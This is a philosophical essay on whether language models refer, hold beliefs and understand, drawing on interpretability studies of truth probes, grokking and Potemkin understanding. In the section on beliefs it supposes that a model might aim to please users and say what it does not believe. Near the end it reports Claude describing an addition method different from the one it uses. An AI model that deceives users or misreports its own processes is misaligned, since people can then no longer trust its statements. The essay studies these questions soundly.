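A language model's words might refer even if the model has no intentions. Millière and Buckner describe Steffen Koch's proposal that a model's design can replace the intention Kripke requires of speakers, which is meant to keep new uses of a name in line with old ones. Engineers build language models to reproduce patterns of past use, so a model won't normally start using "Napoleon" as a name for an aardvark. Koch applies this to proper names and to words for natural kinds, such as "water".

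Names that many people share are a problem for such views. Hattiangadi and Schoubye raise this objection against Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, who proposed that a name in a system's output refers to the main source of the information the system received about it in training. If most of the training text about people called Muhammad concerns a famous boxer, then when a model gives another Muhammad his credit score, the name would refer to the boxer. The obvious repair is to count the prompt as well as the training text. The name in the prompt comes from the customer's own records, so the chain from the prompt leads back to him.

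Jessica Pepp argues that passing on a name needs no intention. Speakers sometimes refer to things involuntarily, and young children use names competently before they could plausibly have complicated intentions about other people's usage. If people can refer to things by mechanically repeating names, a model may be able to as well.

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) examine the idea that models are cultural technologies, like libraries and printing presses. If a page about Shakespeare blows into a broken photocopier, the copy is still about Shakespeare, even though nobody meant to make it. They call this inherited meaning derivative.

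Unlike a photocopier, though, a language model writes new sentences. Lederman and Mahowald use simple programs to show how new sentences could also inherit meaning. One program copies single words at random from human texts. Each name it copies refers to its usual bearer, but if the words happen to form "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the program hasn't produced a meaningful sentence, because their order is a fluke. Another program takes this sentence and replaces the name with a random one. The result might be "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful because the program reliably preserves the sentence's grammar. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that language models preserve the intelligibility of their training text, which is a broader feature than grammar.

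Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that models respond only to statistics. If another community wrote exactly the sentences we do but meant something different by them, a model trained on its texts would have the same weights and give the same outputs as one trained on ours, so it can't be sensitive to meaning. But a photocopier in that community would also produce the same copies as ours, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies are meaningful, so a process can pass meaning on without detecting it.

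Their own explanation is that readers pretend a competent speaker produced the text. They call the result ersatz meaning and agree that people can learn from it. On this view, a reader who takes "Peano" in a chatbot's answer to mean Gödel has made an unhelpful choice rather than a mistake. Most editors would disagree and correct the answer as a false statement about Peano. That favours inherited meaning, although the editors' habit might be part of the pretence.

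### Naming part of a drawing

Inherited meaning can't easily explain new names. Suppose you ask a model to draw an animal out of typed characters and make up names for its parts. The model calls the tail "Morv", and when you ask for a longer Morv, it redraws the animal with a longer tail. No chain in the training text leads from "Morv" to this tail, because neither existed before. Koch's reply doesn't help either, since "Morv" has no past use to continue.

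Lederman and Mahowald call this the novel reference problem. They argue that the simplest explanation is that the model has beliefs and intentions, including the intention to call the tail "Morv". A defender of the library view could add further mechanisms, but Lederman and Mahowald think this would make the view too complicated to be appealing.

In one fairly simple mechanism of this kind, a new name could get its reference through a description, as "Alfred" did. If the model writes "I'll call the tail Morv", the words "the tail" already have an inherited meaning, which could determine what "Morv" refers to. This works less well if the model starts using a name without defining it. It also assumes that a sentence can introduce a name when nobody means to introduce one, which is close to the point in dispute.

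Pepp suggests that a model may need only what she calls basic reference, a capacity to have a particular thing in mind that comes before language and doesn't require full beliefs. A finding by Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt could support this suggestion. According to Millière and Buckner, they reported in 2023 that language models keep track of which attribute belongs to which thing by adding matching vectors to both. If such vectors link "Morv" to the tail, changing them should make the model lengthen the ear instead. That result would show that the model was keeping track of the tail, but not that it had decided to name it.

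### When is a description in terms of beliefs true?

Lederman and Mahowald's explanation relies on interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if they explain its behaviour well. Daniel Dennett, its best-known defender, observed that the easiest way to predict a chess program is often to suppose it wants to protect its queen and believes your bishop threatens the queen. He called this taking the intentional stance.

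*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes the stance as a practical strategy that implies nothing about what the system is really like. Dennett went further in "True Believers" (1981), arguing that to be a believer is simply to be a system whose behaviour this strategy reliably predicts.

Dennett's view still excludes simple objects such as a lectern. We could say that the lectern believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, but we already knew that it would stay put, so its supposed beliefs tell us nothing new. Dennett contrasts this with a stockbroker ordering 500 shares. He imagines Martians who know enough physics to predict the broker's every movement, but who would still miss something if they had no idea of belief or desire. The broker could have placed the order with different movements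 of the fingers or vocal cords, and the market would have reacted in the same way. Describing the broker's beliefs and desires captures what these alternatives have in common. Dennett thinks this pattern is real, so a description that captures it is true as well as convenient.

The same test applies to language models. Someone who did all the model's multiplications by hand could predict each token of "It's Canberra" but might not notice that the model gives the same answer in French, uses it to address a letter to the Australian parliament, and corrects a user who says Sydney. Saying that the model believes Canberra is the capital of Australia summarizes all of this behavior. If the answer changed to Sydney whenever someone rephrased the question, there would be much less of a pattern to summarize.

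Block's lookup table is a difficult case for interpretationists, because it could show the same pattern in conversation. They must either say that the table has beliefs or add a condition about what goes on inside a system.

### From an answer to a whole mind

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, begin with something most users would say without hesitation. Their argument goes roughly like this.

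1. You ask ChatGPT for the capital of France, and it answers your question.
2. Answering a question involves understanding it, having beliefs that bear on it and intending to reply.
3. Such states come only as part of a larger network of beliefs, desires and intentions.
4. So ChatGPT has that network.

They think we're as entitled to the first step with ChatGPT as we are when a person answers. They reject the reply that ChatGPT is "just" autocomplete by pointing out that a hundred-dollar bill is dyed fibre and is still worth a hundred dollars. They also warn against treating mistakes as proof that it has no mind, because small children make things up and give irrelevant answers too. That's fair, but mistakes can still count against a particular belief. For example, a child who can't find France on any map probably doesn't believe much about where it is.

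Freire and colleagues dispute the argument's first step. People also thought that ELIZA understood them, so the impression that a model has answered may come from the user. Cappelen and Dever respond that this impression soon fades with ELIZA but lasts through long conversations with current models. Freire and colleagues reply that accuracy can fall in long conversations, and that better performance might just strengthen the illusion.

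Another critic could accept that ChatGPT answers questions, but only in the sense that a calculator answers "What is 7 × 8?", which involves no intention. Cappelen and Dever devote a chapter to arguing that such remarks about ChatGPT are neither loose talk nor pretence. A third kind of critic denies that a system with one of these mental states must have the others. A system might understand a question well enough to answer it but have no lasting desires, just as McCarthy thought a thermostat could have three beliefs and no others.

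The first step provides some evidence, but how much depends on how often a system without beliefs would give equally good answers. Looking inside the system could help settle that. Cappelen and Dever deny that research on a network's mechanisms can reveal its mental states, which leaves them with few ways to discover that an observation was wrong.

### Beliefs, desires and intentions

Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein are more cautious in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, published in the journal *Philosophy of AI* in 2026. They hold that language models meet several leading theories' standards for representing the world. But they consider it an open question whether models also have beliefs and desires, which would have to guide the models' actions in a reasonably stable way.

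Some evidence about whether models have beliefs comes from games. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split some money, and both get nothing if the other player refuses. In a study by Qiaozhu Mei and colleagues, the older of two ChatGPT models made higher offers if it had already played the responder. GPT-4's offers didn't change, but it asked for less as responder if it had first been the proposer. Coding agents provide richer evidence. They break a task into parts, write a plan, run tests and revise the plan when a test fails. It's natural to say that such an agent believes there is a bug in a certain file and intends to fix it.

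Goldstein and Levinstein see three complications. Users set the agent's goals, each session starts without memories of the last, and training may have produced competing tendencies instead of a coherent set of desires. The third is harder to dismiss than the other two. The first seems the least serious, since employees also get many of their goals from someone else, and the second is weaker now that some assistants save notes between sessions.

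They also consider an argument based on Grace Helton's view that a belief must be able to change in response to evidence. A model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so perhaps it can't believe anything. They reply that a model can still change its answers within a conversation when someone gives it new information, and that this still counts as a change even if it is lost afterwards.

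They worry most about instability, because a small change in wording can produce a very different answer, and it's hard to attribute one set of beliefs to a system that behaves like this. One reply is that each conversation creates a separate agent, so the one that plays chess with you needn't share any goals with the one that wrote you a poem yesterday. This doesn't help if the answers conflict within a single conversation. Another reply is that the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says what it doesn't believe. That could be true, but it would let a defender of this view explain away any inconsistency as a lie, unless researchers had some other way to find out what the model believes.

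### Looking for beliefs inside the network

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), as summarised by Millière and Buckner, propose four conditions that an internal state must meet to count as something like a belief.

- **Accuracy:** the state generally tracks what is true.
- **Coherence:** it respects logic, so a model that treats a sentence as true treats its negation as false.
- **Uniformity:** the same way of reading the state works for different subjects, such as geography and chemistry.
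- **Use:** the model relies on the state when it produces its output.

Several researchers had trained probes that seemed to detect from a network's internal states whether it took a sentence to be true. In another 2024 paper, Levinstein and Herrmann found that such probes, when trained on ordinary statements, did worse than chance on the negations of those statements.

For example, suppose a probe has really learned to detect whether a sentence pairs a country with its capital.

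| Sentence | Correct verdict | Probe's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | True | True |
| Rome is the capital of France | False | False |
| Paris is not the capital of France | False | True |
| Rome is not the capital of France | True | False |

The probe is right about the first two sentences and wrong about the other two. A probe that had learned to recognise simple positive sentences from an encyclopedia would reject all negations, and so be right about half of them. The probes did worse than chance on the negations, which suggests that they were responding to something more like the pairing.

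This failure might belong to the probe and not to the model. Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler (2024) found evidence for that in several models with between 7 and 13 billion weights. Let t be 1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and let p be 1 for an ordinary sentence and −1 for a negated one. They found one direction in the models' internal states that varies with t and another that varies with t × p. A probe may therefore read a mixture of the two:

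reading = a × t + b × t × p

In ordinary sentences p is always 1, so a probe trained only on them can't separate the two parts. If a = 1 and b = 2, "Paris is the capital of France" scores 1 + 2 = 3, and the probe correctly classifies it as true. "Rome is not the capital of France" is also true but scores 1 − 2 = −1, so the probe classifies it as false. By training on both kinds of sentence, Bürger and colleagues isolated the direction that tracks truth in either case. Their method distinguished true statements from false ones with about 94% accuracy.

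Some evidence also suggests that language models use an internal distinction between true and false statements. In 2023 Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark shifted the internal states of Llama 2 models along a direction that separated true from false statements. The models then tended to treat false statements as true, and true ones as false.

These results answer much of the objection from negation, but mostly for short, uncontroversial statements. For such statements, what is true is nearly always what most people accept. A better test would use popular myths, such as the claim that Napoleon was unusually short, in models that answer correctly when asked directly. If the probe still classified the myth as true, it would probably be tracking what people say. Researchers would also need to check that the same state guides an agent's actions over a long task as well as how a model labels a sentence.

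### How sure is the model?

People believe some things more firmly than others. According to Millière and Buckner, Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street (2025) argue that the three usual methods of measuring a language model's confidence are all unreliable, even though language models work with probabilities.

The simplest way to find out how confident a model is in a claim is to ask it. But the model also generates its reply, such as "I'm 90% sure", partly at random, and it may give a different number if asked again.

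Another method is to ask the same question many times and count the answers. The count depends on the temperature the user chose. At a higher temperature, the most likely answer comes up less often, even though the model's confidence hasn't dropped. Fixing the temperature at 1 removes this distortion, but then the count only estimates probabilities the network had already computed.

The remaining option is to read the model's probabilities directly, but they apply to words rather than to claims. Suppose a model is asked for Australia's capital and gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.5 as its first word, "It" 0.3 and "Sydney" 0.2. Most answers that start with "It" may continue "It's Canberra", so 0.5 understates the probability that the model will answer Canberra. You could try to add up the probabilities of all the answers that say the capital is Canberra, but you would have to decide which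 sentences make that claim. Even a perfect total would only give the probability that the model will *say* the capital is Canberra, not whether it treats the claim as true. For example, if the prompt is a story about a liar, a model may be almost certain to write something false.

Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem of wording, because each answer is a single letter. OpenAI reported in 2023 that before GPT-4's later training, its probabilities for the answers closely matched how often they were right, but that the match was worse afterwards. A close match makes the probabilities useful, but it doesn't show that the model has beliefs, because a table of past rainfall can also give accurate probabilities and has no beliefs.

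Frank Ramsey suggested in 1926 that we measure a person's degrees of belief by the bets they are willing to make. Researchers could do something similar with an AI agent by measuring how much it checks before it deletes a file. An agent that is sure the file is a duplicate should check less, but so should one that doesn't mind losing the file. Researchers therefore couldn't work out how sure the agent was without also working out what it wanted.

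## Understanding as grasping how things are connected

A system could have many true beliefs and still understand very little. Suppose two pupils learn Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. If you multiply together the primes on any finite list and add one, the result leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any prime on the list, so its prime factors must be new. Both pupils can recite this. Their teacher then asks them to prove that infinitely many primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, as 3, 7 and 11 do.

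One pupil follows the recipe and gets 3 × 7 × 11 + 1 = 232, which is 8 × 29. Neither 2 nor 29 is the right kind of prime, so the recipe has failed. The other pupil knows why the recipe adds one, and looks for a number that must have a new prime factor of the right kind. Multiplying the product of the list by 4 and subtracting one gives 923, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. A product of primes that each leave a remainder of 1 also leaves a remainder of 1, so 923 must have a prime factor of the right kind. That factor can't be on the list, because 923 is one less than a multiple of every number on it. The factor is 71, since 923 = 13 × 71. Both pupils know the theorem and every line of its proof, but only the second understands how the lines depend on each other.

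### Abilities, models and explanations

Philosophers disagree about what the more successful pupil has. Some say it is the ability to adapt the proof, explain it in other words and say what would happen if a step were different. Others say this ability is only a sign of understanding, which is an inner model of how the steps fit together. A third group emphasises explanations. Duncan Pritchard gives the example of a child whose father tells him that faulty wiring burned their house down. The child knows why the house burned down but doesn't understand why, because he has no idea how wiring could start a fire.

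The accounts usually agree about people, because someone with a good model of a subject can usually handle new cases and explain them, but they can disagree about machines. In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores measurements, while EQUATION calculates d = ½gt², which ignores air resistance. On a test made up largely of stored cases, LOOK-UP is right 83% of the time and EQUATION 76%. If understanding consists of scoring well on the test, LOOK-UP understands falling objects better. Someone who cares about inner models will prefer EQUATION, because it represents how distance depends on time. EQUATION also does better on an ability account if the ability has to cover new cases. For a 2.5-second fall that nobody measured, EQUATION calculates 30.6 metres, while LOOK-UP has no answer.

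Chen and colleagues don't choose between the accounts. They want anyone who claims that a machine understands something to specify the system, the subject and the standard, then check that the evidence supports the claim and narrow it if it doesn't. The system might be a trained network alone, or the network together with its tools and the person prompting it. GPT-4's score on the American bar exam, for example, is evidence that it can answer exam questions about law. In a law student, the same score would also suggest experience and an ability to handle real cases, but nobody can assume that a machine with that score has either.

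They describe two standards that can each stand alone, and two extra requirements that someone might add.

| Standard | What it requires | What would make understanding deeper |
|---|---|---|
| Inner model | The right representations or procedures | More basic principles, such as Newton's laws as opposed to Kepler's |
| Ability | Success on the right range of cases | Better performance, or success on a wider range |
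| History (extra) | A causal connection to the subject | More contact with it, or more direct contact |
| Experience (extra) | The relevant feelings or sensations | Richer or more varied experience |

The last row brings in consciousness, which Goldstein and Stanovsky (2024), in *Do Zombies Understand?*, argue lies behind much of the debate about language models. They imagine a chatbot, Z, that does at least as well as people on every possible language test, apparently without experiencing anything. People who say that Z understands use a functional standard, while people who deny it usually require consciousness. One could also say that the answer depends on how Z works inside. Goldstein and Stanovsky reply, much as Choi did about Block's table, that any shortcut must fail on some test. But nobody can give a real model every possible test, so it still makes sense to look inside.

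### Concepts, facts and principles

Beckmann and Queloz define understanding as grasping connections and use this definition to examine the inner workings of language models. They distinguish three levels of such understanding in a model and propose a mechanism for each.

Conceptual understanding means connecting the many appearances of one thing. Language models do this through features, such as the one for the Golden Gate Bridge. A feature for eyes responds to words for eyes in several languages, the colon in a typed smiley face, and code that draws an eye.

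State-of-the-world understanding connects features to each other. After each attention step, each token's vector passes through a small network with fixed weights. If the vector points strongly in the direction for Michael Jordan, these weights can add the direction for basketball, and the model recalls the sport he played. Such links don't change as the model runs, but a model may also track a changing situation, as Othello-GPT does with its board.

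Linking Jordan to basketball looks more like knowing a fact than like understanding, at least by the standard of the two pupils. A better example comes from the 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) discusses at length. The prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, severe pain in the upper right abdomen and a mild headache, and asked which other symptom to check for. Claude suggested visual disturbances. In producing that answer, it activated features for preeclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy that the prompt hadn't named. When the researchers suppressed those features, Claude instead suggested asking about a loss of appetite, which fits the rival diagnosis of a bile duct problem. So the model went from symptoms to a disease and from the disease to further symptoms, as a doctor would,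 although the analysis covers only a single case.

Principled understanding connects many facts through one rule. Its mechanism is the circuit, a group of components that together carry out a procedure. A simple circuit called an induction head completes repeated patterns. If "Michael Jordan" appears early in a text, one attention head marks "Jordan" as the word that followed "Michael". When "Michael" comes up again, a later head finds the word with that mark and copies it. This works equally well for a random string of tokens, so the procedure is general. Beckmann and Queloz don't count it as grasping a principle, because it doesn't explain or unify any facts. Their main example of grasping a principle is a network that learned to add.

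### Addition on a clock with 113 hours

Five hours after nine o'clock it is two o'clock, because a clock starts again at 12. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add on a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112. On this clock 55 + 71 is 13, because 55 + 71 = 126 and 126 − 113 = 13. They trained the network on about 30% of the 12,769 (113²) possible sums, with their answers, without giving it the rule.

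A neural network trained on a set of sums soon got all of them right but did badly on sums it hadn't seen, so it had memorised the examples. After around 10,000 passes through the same examples, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose sharply to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late jump grokking.

Nanda and colleagues worked out what the network was doing. It places each number a at an angle wa on a circle, where w = 2πk/113 and k is the number of times the circle goes round as a runs from 0 to 113. It stores the angle as two waves, cos(wa) and sin(wa). To add a and b, it multiplies these waves together, using rules from school trigonometry:

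cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The network does not have to subtract 113, because a full turn around a circle ends where it began. It then scores every possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest, at 1, when c is correct.

With one slow circle, the right answer barely wins. For 55 + 71, the answer 13 scores 1 and the answer 14 scores 0.998. A faster circle separates neighbours better but gives high scores to some numbers far from the right one. The network solves this by adding up the scores from several circles. In the main network that Nanda and colleagues analysed, there were five, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the scores are:

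| Answer to 55 + 71 | One slow circle (k = 1) | Five fast circles |
|---|---|---|
| 13 (correct) | 1.000 | 5.00 |
| 14 | 0.998 | −1.97 |
| 29 | 0.630 | 2.59 |

No wrong answer scores higher than 29 does, so the correct one now wins easily.

The researchers also switched off parts of the network at different stages of training, to see how well it did with only its memorised answers or only its circles. The circles had developed gradually while the memorised answers still dominated. Training included a penalty for large weights, which worked against storing thousands of separate answers. Accuracy jumped as the penalty removed those answers.

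The network seems to have found a principle. It replaced a list of answers with a rule that gives the answer to every sum, including sums that weren't in its training data, and the rule works because the trigonometry behind it is true. But the network can do much less with its principle than the pupil who adapted Euclid's proof. It can't add on a clock with 114 hours, find the mistake in someone else's sum or explain why its method works. A pocket calculator also applies a correct rule but can't do any of these things. Unlike the calculator, the network found its rule itself, which is impressive, but on an ability account it understands very little about addition.

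### Do large models find principles too?

Several differences give reason to doubt that large language models work the same way. The small network learned one task with only 12,769 possible facts, and it was trained on the same examples thousands of times with a penalty that favoured simple solutions. A language model learns many tasks at once, is trained on most of its text only a few times and has far more room to store answers.

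The evidence from real models is mixed. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues found in 2025 that Llama 3 does arithmetic with a collection of rough rules, each working only for a limited range of numbers. In 2026 Sheridan Feucht and colleagues found a much more general method in Llama-3.1-8B, which uses the same 28 units for ordinary sums and for questions about months, weekdays and hours. Asked which month comes eight months after June, the model turns June into 6, adds 8 to get 14, and later converts 14 into February. The researchers had expected it to use a separate circle with twelve positions. Reusing one method of addition for different subjects is closer to what the adaptable pupil did, since it connects cases that look different.

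A model may learn even a general method in training and be unable to revise it. Beckmann and Queloz distinguish this crystallised understanding from fluid understanding, the ability to discover a new principle while working on a problem. Researchers often test the fluid kind with ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles in which the solver must work out an unstated rule. Beckmann and Queloz write that language models usually do worse than people at this, but the newest models have improved very quickly. The third version of the test puts the player in unfamiliar games without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the best frontier model scored 0.5% when this version came out in March 2026. In September, the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra had scored 62.7% with the standard set-up, and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own tools for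 managing what the model keeps in view. The scores are strong evidence that Astra can find new rules, but they don't show whether it represents a rule compactly, as the clock network does.

### Potemkin understanding

GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme, the first and third lines rhyme, as do the second and fourth. When it then had to complete a poem whose first line ended with "out", it ended the third line with "soft". When asked whether "out" and "soft" rhyme, it said no.

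Marina Mancoridis and colleagues, who reported this example in 2025, call it Potemkin understanding, after the fake village fronts that Grigory Potemkin supposedly put up to impress Catherine the Great. They tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. After defining a concept, a model had to recognise examples of it, write one that met certain conditions and edit one. The models defined the concepts correctly about 94% of the time, but even then they failed 40% of the time at writing examples, 40% at editing them and slightly more than a quarter of the time at recognising them. The reported figure for recognising examples is 55%, on a scale where 100% is as bad as guessing.

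Mancoridis and colleagues argue that an exam with a few questions can test a person's understanding because people misunderstand things in a limited number of familiar ways. If models misunderstand things in ways no person would, passing the same exam is much weaker evidence that they understand.

This seems right, though people aren't as consistent as the argument suggests. In the early 1990s the physicist Eric Mazur gave his Harvard students a test of basic ideas about force. One student asked whether to answer according to what he had taught them or how she actually thought about these things. Many physics students can recite Newton's third law and still say that in a collision a lorry pushes harder on a car than the car does on the lorry. GPT-4o's mistake is stranger because it could identify its own rhyme as wrong, whereas these students believe their answer.

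Queloz and Beckmann object to the name "Potemkin" because a Potemkin village has nothing behind its front, whereas GPT-4o could explain the rhyme scheme and recognise its own error. They argue that the poem alone can't show whether the model lacked a mechanism for rhyming, failed to activate it, or activated it but another mechanism overrode it. That's true, but in all three cases the user doesn't get the poem they wanted.

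### Writing an answer and judging one

People usually find judging easier than creating. Many readers can recognise a good novel, though hardly any could write one. In *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), Peter West and colleagues found something like the reverse in models. GPT-4 and other systems often matched or beat people at producing an answer, a text or an image, but did worse than people at choosing the best answer from a list or answering questions about what they had just produced.

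Xiang Lisa Li and colleagues gave a simpler example, also in 2023. ChatGPT correctly answered 15 when they asked for 7 + 8, but said "False" when they asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. Across several kinds of task, GPT-4's answers agreed with its own judgments of them 76% of the time.

A person who gave both answers about 7 + 8 would seem not to understand what the question meant. A language model receives the two questions as different texts, and its training may have prepared it much better for one than for the other. If so, more training should help. Li and colleagues trained a 30-billion-weight model on cases where its answers and judgments agreed, and its consistency rose from 60% to 93%.

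Later models also vary widely. Mancoridis and colleagues had models produce an example of a concept, then asked them in a separate conversation whether the example fit the concept. GPT-4o often rejected its own examples, while the reasoning model o3-mini rarely did. The test measures only consistency, so a model that misunderstands a concept the same way each time would also pass. All the models in these studies date from early 2025 or before, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. The results still show that a model can give a good answer without being able to recognize that it is good.

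### A body, and something to lose

Someone who accepts everything so far may still think that a machine lacks something more basic, such as contact with the world, which Chen and colleagues include under history. They imagine an AI therapist that has come to know a patient, Alex, over many sessions. Conversations with a different but very similar Alex would have left the machine in the same state. If we say that it understands only the Alex it talked to, then what a system understands depends on its history as well as on what is inside it.

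A body is one way to get this contact. The case for requiring one seems strongest where models make mistakes that anyone with eyes would avoid. Keller and Eisenmann describe how Tomer Ullman changed a well-known test in which someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and can't see inside. GPT-3.5 passed the original, but when Ullman made the bag transparent, the model didn't consider that the person could now see the popcorn. He concluded that such models probably have no grasp of other minds. In 2025 Pi and colleagues found a simpler cause for many of these errors. The models didn't work out that you can see into a transparent bag, and many of the errors disappeared when the researchers told them this.

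If a sentence can fill the gap, a body seems to be a very good source of connections but not the only one. A defender of embodiment could answer that nobody can write down every such fact about bags, doors and water. The missing facts would make a model trained on text less reliable about physical things, which is a matter of degree, and would hardly affect its understanding of prime numbers.

The philosopher John Haugeland wrote in 1979 that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". To follow a story, a reader has to see why a character is ashamed or afraid, and Haugeland thought that only someone with a life and a reputation to lose could do that. His point is plausible for shame, and Chen and colleagues similarly suggest that it may be impossible to understand grief fully without having felt it.

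The idea that understanding requires having something at stake is less plausible for arithmetic. A mathematician who no longer cares about a theorem still understands it. Haugeland could reply that she cares about other things, such as being right, and that nobody could have learned mathematics without caring about anything. But the clock network, which has nothing to lose, found the connection between thousands of sums. So whether understanding requires something at stake probably depends on the subject.

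### A patchwork of mechanisms

The hardest objection is that a language model is what Beckmann and Queloz call a "motley mix" of general procedures, crude shortcuts and memorised text. In one experiment, Jack Merullo and colleagues removed the weights that mattered only for particular inputs. The model became much worse at reciting text and answering factual questions from memory, but it could still reason and answer questions about a text it was given almost as well as before. So different parts of one model work in very different ways, and we can't tell from a correct answer which part produced it. For example, a version of GPT-2 sorted film reviews accurately but relied partly on the actors' names.

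The usual reply is that people are patchworks too. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. People lowered their ratings after trying to write out an explanation, but we still say that people understand things. Beckmann and Queloz accept the comparison but think that people have an advantage. People can notice when their ideas conflict, as a pupil does on seeing that something has gone wrong when a rule gives 232, and they can look for a few principles that cover everything.

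In their later paper, Queloz and Beckmann argue that we should stop expecting understanding to come from a single mechanism. In people, the abilities to apply an idea, explain it, predict with it and spot mistakes in it tend to go together. In a language model, separate mechanisms may support each ability, so evidence of one is weak evidence of the others. For example, Claude adds 36 and 59 by one method but describes another. Queloz and Beckmann therefore propose attributing understanding for one task or ability at a time. On their account, a model understands what it is doing in a given case if the case activates mechanisms that match the structure of the subject, and those mechanisms work correctly and control the answer. Several mechanisms can meet this condition together, even if each is crude by itself.

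A model trained on taxi routes illustrates what the proposal changes. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network to predict each turn of a taxi in Manhattan. Its turns were nearly always legal, but they occasionally implied streets that can't exist, and the network did badly when the researchers forced it to take detours. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the network was very far from recovering the real map. Queloz and Beckmann, citing their own forthcoming work, report that an accurate map can be read from the network's internal states. They say the network gets lost because it records its own position too weakly on unusual journeys. On their view, the network understands the streets deeply, but that understanding only weakly influences what it does.

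One could object that a driver who gets lost on every detour doesn't understand the city, whatever map is in his head. As with the circuit for syllogisms, a hidden ability can excuse a failure only if researchers find independent evidence of it. Queloz and Beckmann say they found such evidence for the map, but nobody can yet do the same for most of what a frontier model does. Their definition also seems to count a pocket calculator as understanding addition, unless they require more than a correct mechanism that controls the answer. But their approach is useful in practice because it distinguishes models that need to learn a map from models that have a good one and need to learn to use it.

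Some evidence suggests that the second kind of failure is common. Someone who tries to explain Kepler's laws to a child often finds that the half-remembered pieces don't fit together until they have worked through them on paper. In 2026 Constantin Venhoff and colleagues studied reasoning models, which also work through problems in writing, and found that the models' chains of thought consist of a small number of moves, such as planning, checking and going back. The base models could already make these moves. Adding a simple program to choose a base model's next move closed most of the gap between the base and reasoning models.
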